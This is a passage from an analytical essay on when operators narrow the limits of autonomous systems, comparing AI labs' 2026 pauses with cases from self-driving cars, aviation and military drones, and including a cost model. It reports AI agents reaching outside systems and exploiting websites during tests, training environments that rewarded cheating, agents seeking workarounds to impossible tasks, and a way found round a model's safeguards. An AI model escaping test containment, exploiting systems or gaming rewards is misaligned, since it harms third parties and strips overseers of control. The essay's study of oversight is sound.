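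At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a similar incident, in which its models had reached outside systems during tests run with a partner, where somebody had left the internet connected by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused cybersecurity tests by outsiders and its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The tests resumed once partners had promised to isolate them and to check beforehand that each task could be solved, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for workarounds. By 31 August most training had also resumed, with a classifier that catches escape attempts, though some environments were still awaiting human review.

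Anthropic has since tightened its limits again. After finding that its agents had exploited websites, some belonging to US government agencies, it cut off live internet access for all its internal agent evaluations until it is confident it can control and track them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays TechCrunch. No date for restoring access has appeared.

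The April before, Anthropic had restricted its training without a public incident forcing it to. It was adding training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of the environments, and returned each flagged one to use only after a repair. Of the AI cases, this is the closest to the FAA's counting of engine shutdowns. It wasn't enough, since Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the summer's.

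Anthropic and OpenAI mostly restricted work inside their laboratories while continuing to expand their products. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers in August, while it was vetting its own training environments, and OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after restarting its largest run.

The US government has shown that it can tighten limits on AI models from outside the company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Claude models, after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards of one of them. Anthropic had to withdraw both from everyone. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the ban ended 18 days later, with one model widely available and the other open only to American organisations that the government had approved. The ban limited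 who could use the models rather than what the models could do unasked, but it took effect overnight.

### What makes operators pull back

| Case | What set it off | Who narrowed the limit | How long | Envelope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787, 2018 | Cracking blades, no crash | Regulator | Until each aircraft had new parts | As before |
| Uber, 2018 | A death | Company, then the state | Nine months | Narrower, until Uber sold the unit |
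| Cruise, 2023 | A severe injury and a misleading account of it | State regulator | For good | None |
| Replit, 2025 | A customer's public complaint | Company | Still in force, as far as is known | Less reach, much longer runs |
| Claude models, June 2026 | A reported way round the safeguards | Federal government | 18 days | Restored for one model, partly for the other |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A break-in at another company | Company | Two weeks to 39 days | Training restored under more monitoring |
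| OpenAI, September 2026 | Brief internet access | Company | 11 days | Training restored without the internet |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Access to outside systems | Company | Several weeks | Mostly restored, then tightened again |

Every operator in the table tightened something, some within a day, and the Army restricted Patriot's automatic fire after 2003. The common claim that limits loosen easily but hardly ever tighten is therefore wrong about tightening. The cases do suggest that tightening usually comes only after harm that outsiders can see, and that it is short if the operator decides when it ends. For Cruise and the 787, an outside body set the terms for coming back, and the limit either lasted until the operator met them or became permanent.

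The table probably makes the record look better than it is, because it includes only operators whose failures became public. It would leave out cases like the invented airfield, where the day shift left the gun in automatic mode and nothing happened.

Operators resist tightening partly because it costs money. Suppose a wider envelope earns its operator *g* a day, accidents happen *f* times a day on average, and each costs the operator *L*. Widening pays if *fL* is less than *g*. Narrowing the envelope again also costs a lump sum *s* to hire and retrain the people the machine replaced. The operator spreads this sum over the *T* days it expects the restriction to last, so narrowing pays only if *fL* is more than *g* + *s*/*T*.

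With *g* at 10,000 dollars, *L* at a million, *s* at 300,000 and *T* at 30, widening pays if accidents happen less often than once in 100 days, but narrowing again pays only if they happen more often than once in 50. An operator who widens and then learns that the true rate is one in 70 days would have done better not to widen, but narrowing would now cost more than carrying on. If others bear nine tenths of the damage, the operator's *L* falls to 100,000 dollars, and narrowing pays only if accidents happen more often than once in five days.

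This helps to explain who tightened quickly. *s* is small for an AI company pausing a training run, because its engineers are still there, and larger for a firm that has to put second drivers back into its cars. The companies that tightened also had a lot to lose from another accident, such as customers, a permit or a stock market launch. Pausing could hurt them too. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training on a new model by more than a month over security, and warned investors that such pauses could leave it behind its competitors (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026)).

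### Why this is harder in war

Russia lost little when its drone hit the flats in Zaporizhzhia, and *L* is close to zero for any army striking behind enemy lines. The Tempe crash killed someone on an American street, was caught on video and led to a federal investigation that took 20 months. When a drone strikes the wrong truck at night in occupied territory, the other side collects the wreckage, and the army that launched the drone may never learn of the mistake.

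An army has no permit for an authority to suspend. An ally could withhold its bases, or a supplier its chips, but either would be acting against a friend in the middle of a war. Pausing is also riskier for an army. OpenAI lost 11 days of training to competitors, but a brigade that grounded its drones for that long to look for software faults could lose the territory it was holding.

The aviation method also works less well at the front, where an enemy changes its jamming, decoys and camouflage as soon as it learns what the software looks for. An engine that ran reliably over the Atlantic last year will probably do so next year, but a weapon's record over a year at one level of autonomy is a weaker guide to the next. A force could still log every wrong target and near miss, as the FAA counts engine shutdowns, but it would have to judge from months of data, sometimes weeks.

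Armies have still tightened limits in wartime. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses where civilians might be. The United Nations counted 828 civilians killed by pro-government forces in 2008 and 596 in 2009. Some of McChrystal's soldiers complained that the rule put them in danger. He thought civilian deaths were turning Afghans against the coalition and could lose it the war, so for him *L* was high even though the dead weren't his own people. The coalition also had enough soldiers and firepower to survive with less bombing. In 2017, when there were far fewer troops in the country and the Taliban was gaining ground, the Pentagon loosened the rules on air strikes.
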